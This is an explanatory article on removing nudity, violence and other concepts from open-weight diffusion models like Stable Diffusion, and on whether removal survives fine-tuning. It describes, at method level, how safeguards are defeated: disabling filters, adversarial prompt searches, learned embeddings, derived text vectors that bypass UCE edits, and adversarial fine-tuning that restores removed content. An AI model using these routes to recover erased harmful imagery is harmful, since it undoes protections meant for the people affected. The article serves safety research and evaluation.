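# Whether content removed from open-weight image models stays removed after fine-tuning

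## What does it mean to remove content from an image model whose weights are public?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into an image step by step, guided by a text prompt. Stable Diffusion, the best-known example, is open-weight, which means anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), run it on their own machine and change it. These models learn from enormous collections of web images, including nudity, gore and other material that a developer may not want them to produce. One response is removal, which means fine-tuning or editing the trained model so that it stops producing a chosen category of content. Research papers also call this concept erasure or unlearning.

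Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a comparatively small dataset, and anyone who has the weights can do it. Fine-tuning can both remove content and restore it. The return of removed content after fine-tuning is called resurgence, and it can happen whether or not the person fine-tuning the model wants it.

### From noise to image

Training starts by spoiling images. Take an image $x_0$, draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix the two:

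$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the number of the step and $\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as $t$ rises. At an early step $\alpha_t$ is close to 1 and the image has only a light grain. By the last step, $T$, almost nothing but noise is left. The network, written $\epsilon_\theta$ with $\theta$ for its weights, receives the noised image and the step number and outputs an estimate of the noise that went in. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the squared error of that estimate, averaged over images, noise draws and steps:

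$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

The notation is close to that of *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024), whose removal method builds directly on this loss.

Generation runs the other way, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image and the sampling program removes some of it. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) explains that the predicted noise approximates the gradient of the log-probability of the noised image, scaled and with its sign reversed, so subtracting it moves the image towards more probable ones. The model's ability to generate nudes, for example, comes from noise predictions that depend on weights spread across the network. Removing that content means changing those predictions, because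 the model stores no pictures that a developer could delete, apart from the occasional memorised training image.

In practice, diffusion happens entirely in a compressed space rather than on pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, pointed out that training the strongest pixel-based models often took hundreds of GPU days, much of it spent on detail that nobody can see. They first trained an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and a decoder that restores the image from it. In the formulas above, $x_0$ stands for this latent. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model with three parts: a text encoder, the noise-predicting network (a U-Net in the versions that most removal research uses) and the decoder. Removals mostly change the U-Net.

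### How the prompt steers the image

The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or fragment of a word. These reach the image through cross-attention, the layers in which the prompt steers the picture. Rombach and colleagues define the operation as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where the queries $Q$ come from the image in progress, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. For each location in the image, the layer compares its query with the key of every word, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and passes back the correspondingly weighted mix of values. Three learned matrices produce $Q$, $K$ and $V$. Two of them act only on text, so a developer who edits those two changes what a word does to an image and leaves the rest of the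 network alone.

That makes cross-attention an obvious place to remove a concept, but it isn't the only part of the model that represents one. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared images of cars that Stable Diffusion made with and without the word "car" in the prompt. The contribution of cross-attention depended on the word, while self-attention, in which parts of the image exchange information, helped to form the car in both cases. A model can evidently draw something the prompt doesn't name, using layers that don't read the prompt.

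Classifier-free guidance is the last piece of the machinery. During training, Ho and Salimans blank out the prompt at random, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with a prompt $c$ and without one. At generation the sampler runs both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + s\,[\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\,]$$

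When the guidance scale $s$ is above 1, images follow the prompt more closely and vary less. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule with $w = s - 1$.) The bracketed term is what the prompt adds to the prediction. Reversing its sign for an unwanted word moves the image away from that word, and several removal methods use this idea to set a training target.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. If $W_0$ is one of the network's weight matrices, training replaces it with $W_0 + \Delta W$, and $\Delta W$ has as many free entries as $W_0$ itself. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, restricts the change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze $W_0$ and write the update as a product of two thin matrices:

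$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than either $d$ or $k$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, this means training 8,000 numbers instead of a million. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Hu and colleagues worked with language models. On GPT-3, they cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and training memory to about a third.

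LoRA matters for removal because it makes fine-tuning affordable for hobbyists and because the add-on is separable. Its owner can merge $BA$ into the weights, after which the model runs like any other, or subtract it again to recover $W_0$. Developers can also use LoRA for the removal itself, as Park and colleagues did with adapters of rank 32. But a removal that ships as a separate file alongside the original weights offers no protection, because the user can choose not to load it.

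### Why a filter is not enough

A company that hosts an image model on its own servers can refuse a prompt, or scan the finished image and withhold it. Such a filter protects the service even when the model can produce the content, though Park and colleagues note that it also blocks some innocent images.

None of this control carries over to a published model. Gandikota and colleagues recount that the first Stable Diffusion came with a simple filter for sexual images, which users could easily disable because the code and weights were public. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that input and output filters can be well worth releasing alongside open-weight models in general, but that anyone who has the model can trivially turn them off.

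Methods that steer the image during generation have the same weakness, since they too are extra code around the network. The usual classification of methods somewhat obscures this. *TEA* (2026), for example, separates training-based methods, which update the model's parameters, from training-free ones, which include both steering during generation and direct edits of the cross-attention weights by formula. For an open-weight release, these two training-free approaches should be classified separately, because weight edits are included in the download, whereas steering depends on a script that the user may never run.

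The developer has to change the weights, either by retraining on filtered data, which is very expensive, or by removing the content after training. In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their removal method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". That was fair in the sense that there is no longer a separate safeguard to switch off, but it overlooked that a user with the weights can train the model further. It also assumes that the unmodified model is not publicly available. Park and colleagues therefore say that a developer should apply their method before releasing the weights. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the usual test model, has long been public in its original form, so removing content from it can test a method but does not protect anyone.

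### Four levels of challenge

The mildest test of whether content has been removed is an ordinary prompt. A user asks the modified model for the content in plain words, or enters a harmless prompt that used to produce it by accident.

Adversarial prompts and learned embeddings are the next level up, and they also leave the weights unchanged. An adversarial prompt is a string of words, sometimes garbled, that a search procedure has found to get around the removal. Some of these procedures are black-box, meaning they don't need access to the diffusion model's weights. A learned embedding does require that access, because the attacker uses the model's gradients to fit a new word vector to example images, a technique called textual inversion. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) adds another input of this kind, the inverted latent, which is starting noise reconstructed from an existing picture.

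Benign fine-tuning changes the weights. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) define an "unintentional attacker" as a user or provider who trains the model in the standard way on strictly harmless data, without intending to recover the removed content. Their example is someone who fine-tunes a model on classical sculpture or beach photography after nudity has been removed from it.

Adversarial fine-tuning is the same operation as benign fine-tuning, but the person doing it wants the removed content back. The training data can look the same in both cases. Alam and colleagues describe earlier studies in which an attacker deliberately picks innocent images that resemble the removed category. Some papers call this benign fine-tuning, but the attacker's purpose makes it adversarial.

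A model that passes one level can still fail the next, and the gap between ordinary prompts and learned embeddings can be wide. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) removed ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then used a classifier to measure how often the removed concept still appeared. With ESD-x, which fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, the rate was 3.6% for ordinary prompts and 65.9% for learned embeddings. With UCE, which edits the cross-attention weights by formula, the rates were 4.4% and 71.2%.

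Results vary even within one level. With RECE, another formula-based edit, the concept appeared in 7.2% of images under an adversarial prompt search and in 58.2% under learned embeddings. STEREO, a method that trains against such searches, kept both figures below 7%. But when Lu and colleagues gave the STEREO model an unfinished image that the original model had worked on for 10 of its 50 steps, the concept appeared in 21.2% of the completed images, compared with 78.0% when the original model finished its own images. STEREO's robustness also came with more damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in 52.8% of STEREO's images, against 75.0% for UCE. These tests covered objects and painting styles, so the exact figures may not apply to nudity or gore.

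None of those tests changed any weights, so they don't show whether a removal survives either kind of fine-tuning. A person who wants the content back can do anything a benign user does, so a removal that withstood every possible adversarial run on a given budget would also withstand every benign run on that budget. No experiment covers every possible run, however, so a removal that survives the one attack its developers tried can still fail when a benign user fine-tunes the model on beach photographs.

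### Durability depends on the later trainer's budget

Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. If so, whether a removal lasts depends on the amount of fine-tuning, and it makes sense to ask how much is needed to bring the content back. Durability is how well a removal survives later fine-tuning with a given amount of data and number of training steps.

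Alam and colleagues supply the basic quantity. Let $h$ be a harmfulness score, for instance the percentage of images that a detector flags when the model runs through a fixed set of harmful prompts. The drift is the score after fine-tuning minus the score before it:

$$\Delta_h = h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}}$$

Each value of $\Delta_h$ applies to a single fine-tuning budget. Durability is the whole curve of $\Delta_h$ as the budget grows, since two removals with the same drift after 100 steps may differ greatly after 1,000. A durability figure should also be reported with $h_{\text{before}}$, because drift doesn't show the starting point. If one removal goes from 2% harmful images to 12% and another goes from 40% to 45%, the second has the smaller drift but is much worse protection.

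A fine-tuning budget can be measured in images, training steps, computing time, money or human effort, and these measures can give very different impressions. Casper and colleagues, who draw mostly on language models, observe that even where a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, running those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether finding suitable training data is much of an obstacle. A removal that withstands a hobbyist with twenty holiday pictures may therefore offer little protection against a determined person with a rented GPU, so anyone who claims a removal is durable has to specify which of the two they mean.

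### How researchers measure removal

Most measurements of harm use a standard set of prompts. A common one is Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), which has 4,703 prompts, many without explicit terms. Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 images with exposed body parts among those the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from these prompts.

Researchers count nudity with NudeNet, software that finds and labels body parts, and each team decides which labels count as nudity. Park and colleagues use four labels, which cover exposed genitals, anus and female breasts. A team that also counts bare feet or stomachs will report higher figures for the same images, so nudity counts from different papers are often not comparable.

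Violence is harder to detect than nudity because no list of body parts defines it. The older tool is Q16, a general classifier for inappropriate images. Newer work tends to use vision-language models, which can answer questions about an image in words. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o each image and asked whether it might offend, threaten or cause anxiety. Alam and colleagues dropped Q16 because of doubts about its reliability and combined NudeNet with LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model built for safety judgements. They also checked the combination against human judgements, which more papers should do. On 250 images with three human annotators each, it wrongly flagged 10% of the safe images and missed 11% of the unsafe ones, and for violence it missed 17%. If those rates held elsewhere, a model that never produced a harmful image would still have around 10% of its images flagged, and a difference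 of two or three points between methods would mean little.

Papers on attacks often report a defence success rate, the share of images made under attack in which the detector finds none of the removed content. If the removed content is nudity, a picture of coloured static counts as a success. Park and colleagues' model produced completely corrupted images when attacked with learned embeddings. That may be an acceptable way to fail, but the rate counts such images the same as clean, safe pictures.

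Hence the second group of measures, which track what the model keeps. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a large batch of generated images with a batch of real ones. An image-recognition network turns every image into a list of features, and FID measures how far apart the two batches lie in the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of those features:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert_2^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

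The subscripts stand for real and generated, and a lower FID is better. The CLIP score measures how closely an image matches its prompt. CLIP is a model that represents images and texts as vectors in a common space, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the prompt's, usually multiplied by 100. Park and colleagues measured an FID of 13.52 and a CLIP score of 30.95 for the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 on captions from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

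Both are averages over many images, so a model could change every image and leave the averages almost the same. LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, can detect those changes. Researchers give the original and modified models the same prompt and starting noise, then measure the distance between the resulting images. Good scores on everyday photographs are weak evidence of how the model handles harmless subjects close to the removed category. Park and colleagues concede that their method may affect unrelated concepts that share too many visual features with what it removes. For nudity, these could plausibly include swimwear or medical drawings.

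## How do methods that change the response to words remove content?

Classifier-free guidance strengthens a word's effect on the image by exaggerating what the word adds to the noise prediction. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), the method from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, trains the network to do the opposite. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) changes the response to words with a formula instead of training. Both methods date from 2023. Most of the removals whose durability researchers have measured build on one of them or use them for comparison, and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still uses both as baselines.

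### ESD: training against the word's own contribution

Let $\theta^*$ be the frozen weights of the original model, $\theta$ the weights in training and $c$ the unwanted word. Gandikota and colleagues want the new model to produce an image $x$ less often the more strongly the original model associates $x$ with $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\,|\,x)^{\eta}}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the removal. Bayes' rule replaces $P(c|x)$ with $P(x|c)P(c)/P(x)$, and the gradient of the logarithm is then

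$$(1+\eta)\,\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\,\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x\,|\,c)$$

Noise predictions stand in for these gradients, up to a scale factor, so the frozen model can compute a training target. If $\delta_c$ is what the word adds to its prediction, the target is the prediction without the word minus $\eta$ times $\delta_c$:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\,\delta_c, \qquad \delta_c = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)$$

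This is the guidance formula with $s = -\eta$. Suppose that at one point in the latent the original model predicts 0.5 without the word and 0.7 with it. The word adds 0.2, so with $\eta = 1$ the target is $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$.

In each training step, the model being trained produces a partly denoised image from the prompt $c$. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the word and once without. The training program combines the two predictions into a target and adjusts $\theta$ to bring the trained model's prediction with the word closer to that target. Gandikota and colleagues run 1,000 such steps, each on one image. The developer supplies only the word and no images.

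The ESD-x variant fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, which suits removing an artist's style when a prompt names the artist. The ESD-u variant fine-tunes all the other layers of the U-Net. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity, because it should be removed even when the prompt doesn't mention it. On the I2P prompts, ESD-u cut the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers trained from scratch on filtered data for 150,000 GPU-hours, produced 417 such images.

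Stronger removal does more damage to unrelated content. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity that ESD-u removed from 83% to 92%, but the drop in a classifier's accuracy on images of unrelated objects grew from 7% to 34%. Some removals were also superficial. After Gandikota and colleagues removed "church", the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the images, down from 73.8%, because the model had dropped features such as crosses but kept the building.

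Later papers don't all test the same version of ESD. *Continual Concept Erasure* runs ESD-x for 200 steps per concept at ten times the original learning rate, and *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) also mainly uses ESD-x. A durability figure for "ESD" is hard to interpret unless the paper names the variant, and a figure for ESD-x is weak evidence of how durable the version that ESD's designers recommend for nudity is.

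### UCE: rewriting the text matrices by formula

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change only the two matrices in each cross-attention layer that turn text into keys and values. The keys determine where in the image a word acts, and the values determine what it contributes there. Let $W^{\text{old}}$ be one of these matrices. The developer chooses a set $E$ of text vectors $c_i$ to remove, a target output $v_i^*$ for each, and a set $P$ of text vectors $c_j$ to preserve. The new matrix $W$ should minimise

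$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert Wc_i - v_i^* \rVert_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j \rVert_2^2$$

The first sum measures how far the unwanted words are from their new outputs, and the second how far the preserved words have moved from their old ones. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives the solution directly:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

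For nudity, the target is the output that the original matrix gives for an empty prompt. The edit takes less than a minute.

A two-dimensional example shows what happens. Let the old matrix be the identity, so that every word vector comes out as it went in. The unwanted word is $(1,0)$, its new target is the output of $(0,1)$, and $(0,1)$ itself is the word to preserve. The first bracket is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

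and the second is the identity, so

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The unwanted word used to produce $(1,0)$ and now produces $(0,1)$, while the preserved word still produces $(0,1)$. The rest of the network (the text encoder, the self-attention layers and the decoder) is unchanged. The layers that turned $(1,0)$ into a picture still can, but the unwanted word no longer produces it.

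The formula needs an inverse, which exists only if the chosen words between them cover every direction of the text space. The two words in the example do. Real text vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so the UCE team also preserves each basis direction of the space, a safeguard that has a side effect. If the example preserves both basis directions with a weight of 0.1, the new matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1/11&0\\10/11&1\end{pmatrix}$$

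The unwanted word now produces about $(0.09, 0.91)$, so the removal looks nearly complete. But this matrix is invertible, so some input must still produce the old output. Here that input is $(11,-10)$, which may not be near any ordinary word but can still be given to the matrix.

UCE disturbs a model less than ESD does and also removes less. Gandikota and colleagues measured a 49% reduction in nudity for UCE and 64% for ESD-u. The ESD paper had reported 83% for ESD-u on the same prompts, perhaps because it used different detector settings. On everyday captions, LPIPS, which measures how much images change, was 0.12 for UCE and 0.23 for ESD-u. UCE could remove 100 artists' styles in a single edit with little loss, but at 500 artists the CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 31.32 to 21.06, which means the images had largely stopped matching their prompts.

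### Closing the remaining routes: MACE and RECE

The text encoder mixes information between the words of a prompt, so in "a photo of a puppy" the vectors for the other words also carry some information about the puppy. When Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, replaced the vector for "puppy" with the one for the marker that ends the prompt, Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy. Their method therefore has three stages, all of which change only the key and value matrices. First, a closed-form edit gives the surrounding words the keys and values they would have if the prompt named something generic, such as "sky" instead of "airplane". Then a separate LoRA for each concept is trained to suppress attention to the concept's name in the part of the image where the object would appear. Finally, a second closed-form edit merges all the LoRAs into the weights, so the user has no add-on to detach.

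MACE trains mostly on later denoising steps, because in the early ones a portrait could still become almost anybody, which matters when two people share a name. After MACE removed 100 celebrities, a face detector recognised them in 4.3% of the images, compared with 96.5% before, and still recognised 100 other celebrities in 84.6%. Accounting for surrounding words also seems to help with synonyms. After removing a kind of object, Lu and colleagues prompted the model with three synonyms for it, and a classifier still found the object in 10.5% of images on average, compared with 23.2% for UCE and 31.6% for ESD-x.

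RECE addresses the problem that the vector $(11,-10)$ illustrates. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, searched for the text vector that a UCE-edited model treats most like the original model treated "nudity". The edited model still produced nude images when prompted with that vector, although the word itself now produced landscapes and other unrelated pictures. RECE applies the UCE edit to the new vector as well, derives another vector from the edited model, and repeats the process, three times for nudity. Each edit changes only the key and value matrices, giving the new vector a harmless output. The first version of this loop badly damaged unrelated images, so Gong and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the derived vectors small. On I2P, RECE left 66 detected body parts, compared with 186 for UCE.

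### Choosing the weights: SalUn and EraseDiff

The methods described so far fix in advance which layers to change. *SalUn* (2023) instead selects individual weights, which may be anywhere in the U-Net. It computes how strongly each weight affects a loss that measures forgetting, then trains only the weights with the largest gradients and freezes the rest. Fine-tuning teaches the model to respond to a prompt for the unwanted concept with the noise prediction for a different one, for example a clothed person in place of a nude one. Ordinary training on other images maintains the model's general ability.

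EraseDiff treats removal as two nested optimisation problems. The inner problem is to make the network fail on the images it should forget, by training it towards noise that doesn't match the noise in those images. The outer problem is to keep its performance on all other images as high as possible while meeting the inner goal. This nesting is meant to avoid the conflict that results from simply adding a forgetting loss to a retaining loss. EraseDiff isn't restricted to changing cross-attention, so it can alter layers that don't receive the prompt. Unlike ESD and UCE, it needs example images of what the developer wants to remove.

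### Training against adversarial prompts: AdvUnlearn and STEREO

ESD trains on a fixed description of the concept, but an attacker can use a different one. During training, AdvUnlearn repeatedly searches for an adversarial prompt that makes the current model produce the removed content, then trains the model on that prompt with an ESD-style target. A further penalty keeps the model's behaviour on a set of other concepts close to the original. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* reports that AdvUnlearn's designers tried the method on different layers of the text encoder and the U-Net, and that changing the text encoder gave the best robustness against adversarial prompts.

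The finding that the text encoder is the most robust place to defend against prompts makes sense for a hosted service, where every request has to pass through it. It is much less reassuring for an open-weight release, where changing only the text encoder may be one of the weakest defenses against someone who holds the weights. The U-Net can still draw everything it could before, and the user can replace the text encoder because it is a separate part.

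STEREO also trains against attacks but separates the search from the final removal. In the first stage, it alternates between removing the concept and searching for a learned embedding that restores it, keeping each one it finds. In the second, it returns to the original model and fine-tunes the U-Net once to move away from all the collected embeddings and towards a related harmless concept, used as an anchor to limit the damage. The tests by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues showed that STEREO works well against prompts and embeddings but noticeably harms unrelated concepts.

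### What changed in 2026

UCE adds a removal error to a preservation error and accepts a compromise between them. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HOSE*, replace that compromise with a constraint. They collect text vectors from everyday captions as the columns of a matrix $C_P$, and find the directions in which these captions have almost no content, namely the eigenvectors of $C_P C_P^{\top}$ with eigenvalues below a threshold. If $U$ holds those eigenvectors, the projection $UU^{\top}$ confines the edit to them:

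$$W = W^{\text{old}} + \Delta W\, UU^{\top}$$

Multiplying an everyday caption by $UU^{\top}$ gives nearly zero, so the edit hardly affects it. In the first version of the two-dimensional example, the only free direction is $(1,0)$, and HOSE produces the same matrix as UCE. The two methods give different matrices when the unwanted word overlaps with text that the developer wants to keep, as real words generally do.

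HOSE also sets a strict threshold in the early layers of the U-Net, because a disturbance there affects every later layer, and a looser one in most of the deeper layers, which carry more of the meaning. This protects image quality but removes less content. With the loose threshold in every layer, the detector found 54 body parts instead of 116, but the FID rose from 34.9 to 40.3.

The table gives the number of body parts that each team detected with NudeNet in images generated from the I2P prompts. All three teams started from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

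| Team | Unmodified model | ESD | UCE | The team's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 646 | 121 | 186 | 66 (RECE) |
| Lu and colleagues | 743 | 123 | 182 | 111 (MACE) |
| Wei and colleagues | 560 | 147 | 159 | 116 (HOSE) |

The first two teams used ESD-u. Wei and colleagues set a stricter detection threshold and removed violence along with nudity, so their row isn't directly comparable with the others. In their own test, RECE left 98 detections, fewer than HOSE. The totals also include armpits and feet. For exposed female breasts alone, HOSE left 56 detections, more than any of the five methods it was compared with, while RECE left 20. Even these counts need some caution, because in one table the number of female breasts detected in the unmodified model's images rises from 216 to 236 as the threshold becomes stricter, which can't happen if the images are the same.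 HOSE has a clearer advantage in image quality, with the best FID of the six methods.

Other recent work differs more from the original approach. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* keeps the closed-form edit but defines the unwanted concept by the activations it produces in the cross-attention layers, rather than by the text vectors of a few prompts that name it. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses reward optimisation to remove content from flow-matching models, a newer family that learns a path from noise to image instead of predicting the noise.

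### Does the visual knowledge remain?

One objection to these methods is that they stop words from producing the content but leave the model able to draw it. This is true of UCE by construction, since it changes only the layers that read text. The vectors that Gong and colleagues derived show that the remaining ability is usable. Ordinary language can sometimes elicit the content too. *Receler* (2023) reports that ESD and UCE failed on paraphrased prompts, producing images that closely resembled the original model's, and *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection* describes the same problem with closed-form edits in general.

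Gandikota and colleagues offered a partial answer from the start with ESD-u, which changes the layers that help form an object whether or not the prompt names it. It is the best answer among the word-based methods, but its training target still comes from the difference a particular word makes, so training does not push the model to change anything the word fails to evoke. One would expect this to produce the church without its crosses.

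MACE, RECE and the adversarial methods change the model's response to more of the inputs that lead to the content. This makes the content harder to reach with a prompt, which is valuable in itself. But RECE changes only the cross-attention layers, however many rounds it runs, and AdvUnlearn leaves the U-Net unchanged when it trains the text encoder.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in HOSE. Under one of the adversarial prompt attacks, 20.0% of their model's images in the violence test were still harmful, compared with 11.0% for RECE. They explain that violence has no fixed appearance and isn't confined to cross-attention, so the visual layers "may still retain and reconstruct residual semantics". They didn't test whether the removal survives later fine-tuning. Removing content from the visual layers is also difficult, because harmless images depend on the same visual knowledge.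 A model that draws swimmers or medical illustrations has to know what bodies look like. A single word only crudely separates these images from the ones a developer wants to remove, which is a good reason to train on pairs of images instead.

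## How does preference optimisation remove content without a reward model?

To remove content, preference optimisation uses pairs of images, each with an unsafe image and a safe one that otherwise resembles it. It trains the model to favour the safe image, and measures every change against a reference model, a frozen copy of the original. Park and colleagues call their version Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO).

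The loss comes from work on language models. Developers used to train a reward model to score answers as people would, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the second stage has a solution that can be written as a formula, which makes the separate reward model unnecessary. The derivation also explains much of what this kind of removal can and can't do.

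### From preferences to rewards

Let $x^+$ be the safe image and $x^-$ the unsafe one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, gives each image a numerical reward $r(x)$ and assumes that the probability of preferring one image depends only on the difference:

$$P(x^+ \succ x^-) = \sigma\big(r(x^+) - r(x^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 in favour of $x^+$ gives 0.88. To learn $r$ from human judgements, a developer would minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x^+) - r(x^-))$ over many judged pairs. Removing content doesn't require human judgements, because the developer has already decided that the safe image is always preferred.

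### The best model for a given reward

Suppose for the moment that the reward is known. The developer wants a model $p$ that produces images with high rewards but stays close to the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$ over images that the new model produces. It is zero when the new model $p$ and the old model $p_{\text{ref}}$ assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the new model produces more images that were improbable under the old one. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the penalty counts during training.

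Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into a minimisation:

$$\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} - \frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution, with $Z$ as the constant that makes its probabilities add up to one:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Substituting $p^*$ into the minimisation leaves $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*) - \log Z$. The second term doesn't depend on $p$. The first is never negative and is zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimum.

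Suppose the original model produces safe and unsafe images equally often, and the reward is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. With $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies the safe half by $e \approx 2.72$ and leaves the unsafe half unchanged, which gives 73% safe and 27% unsafe after rescaling. With $\beta = 0.5$, the split is 88% to 12%. With $\beta = 0.1$, about one image in 22,000 is still unsafe. An exponential is never zero, so as long as the rewards are finite, the ideal solution keeps some probability on every image the original model could produce, including the unsafe ones.

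### Replacing the reward with a ratio

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal model:

$$r(x) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \beta\log Z$$

Nobody can compute $Z$ for images, since it is a sum over every possible picture. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $\beta \log Z$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting the model in training, $p_\theta$, in the place of $p^*$ gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

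$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^+)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^-)}\right)\right]$$

The reward is now a comparison between two copies of the same network. An image counts as rewarded if the new copy assigns it a higher probability than the old one did. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any Bradley-Terry reward has an equivalent of this form that gives the same preferences and the same optimal model.

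If $u$ stands for everything inside $\sigma$, the gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\,\sigma(-u)\,\nabla_\theta u$$

The factor $\sigma(-u)$ is the gradient weight. Training starts with two identical copies of the model, so $u = 0$ and the weight is 0.5. The weight falls towards zero as the trained copy learns to rank the pair correctly, and rises towards one if it ranks the pair the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could cause a language model to degenerate.

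### From likelihoods to denoising errors

A language model can compute the probability of a sentence directly, but a diffusion model can't do this for an image because it would have to add up the probabilities of all the denoising paths that could have led to that image. Diffusion-DPO, the adaptation that DUO uses, works around this in several steps, which Park and colleagues describe, as do Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*.

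The first step assigns the reward to the whole path from noise to image instead of the image alone. The same algebra then gives a loss containing the ratio of two path probabilities. The logarithm of this ratio is a sum of $T$ log-ratios, one for each denoising step. Working out which paths the model would have taken to a given image is impractical, so training approximates them with the ordinary noising process, adding noise to the image and evaluating one step chosen at random.

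When training replaces the full sum with single random steps, it minimises an upper bound on the loss derived for the full sum. This is because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average loss over the steps is at least as large as the loss of the average.

The last step turns probabilities into errors. Each denoising step draws from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed variance $s_t^2$ and a mean that depends on the predicted noise. For two Gaussians with the same variance, the average log-ratio comes down to squared distances:

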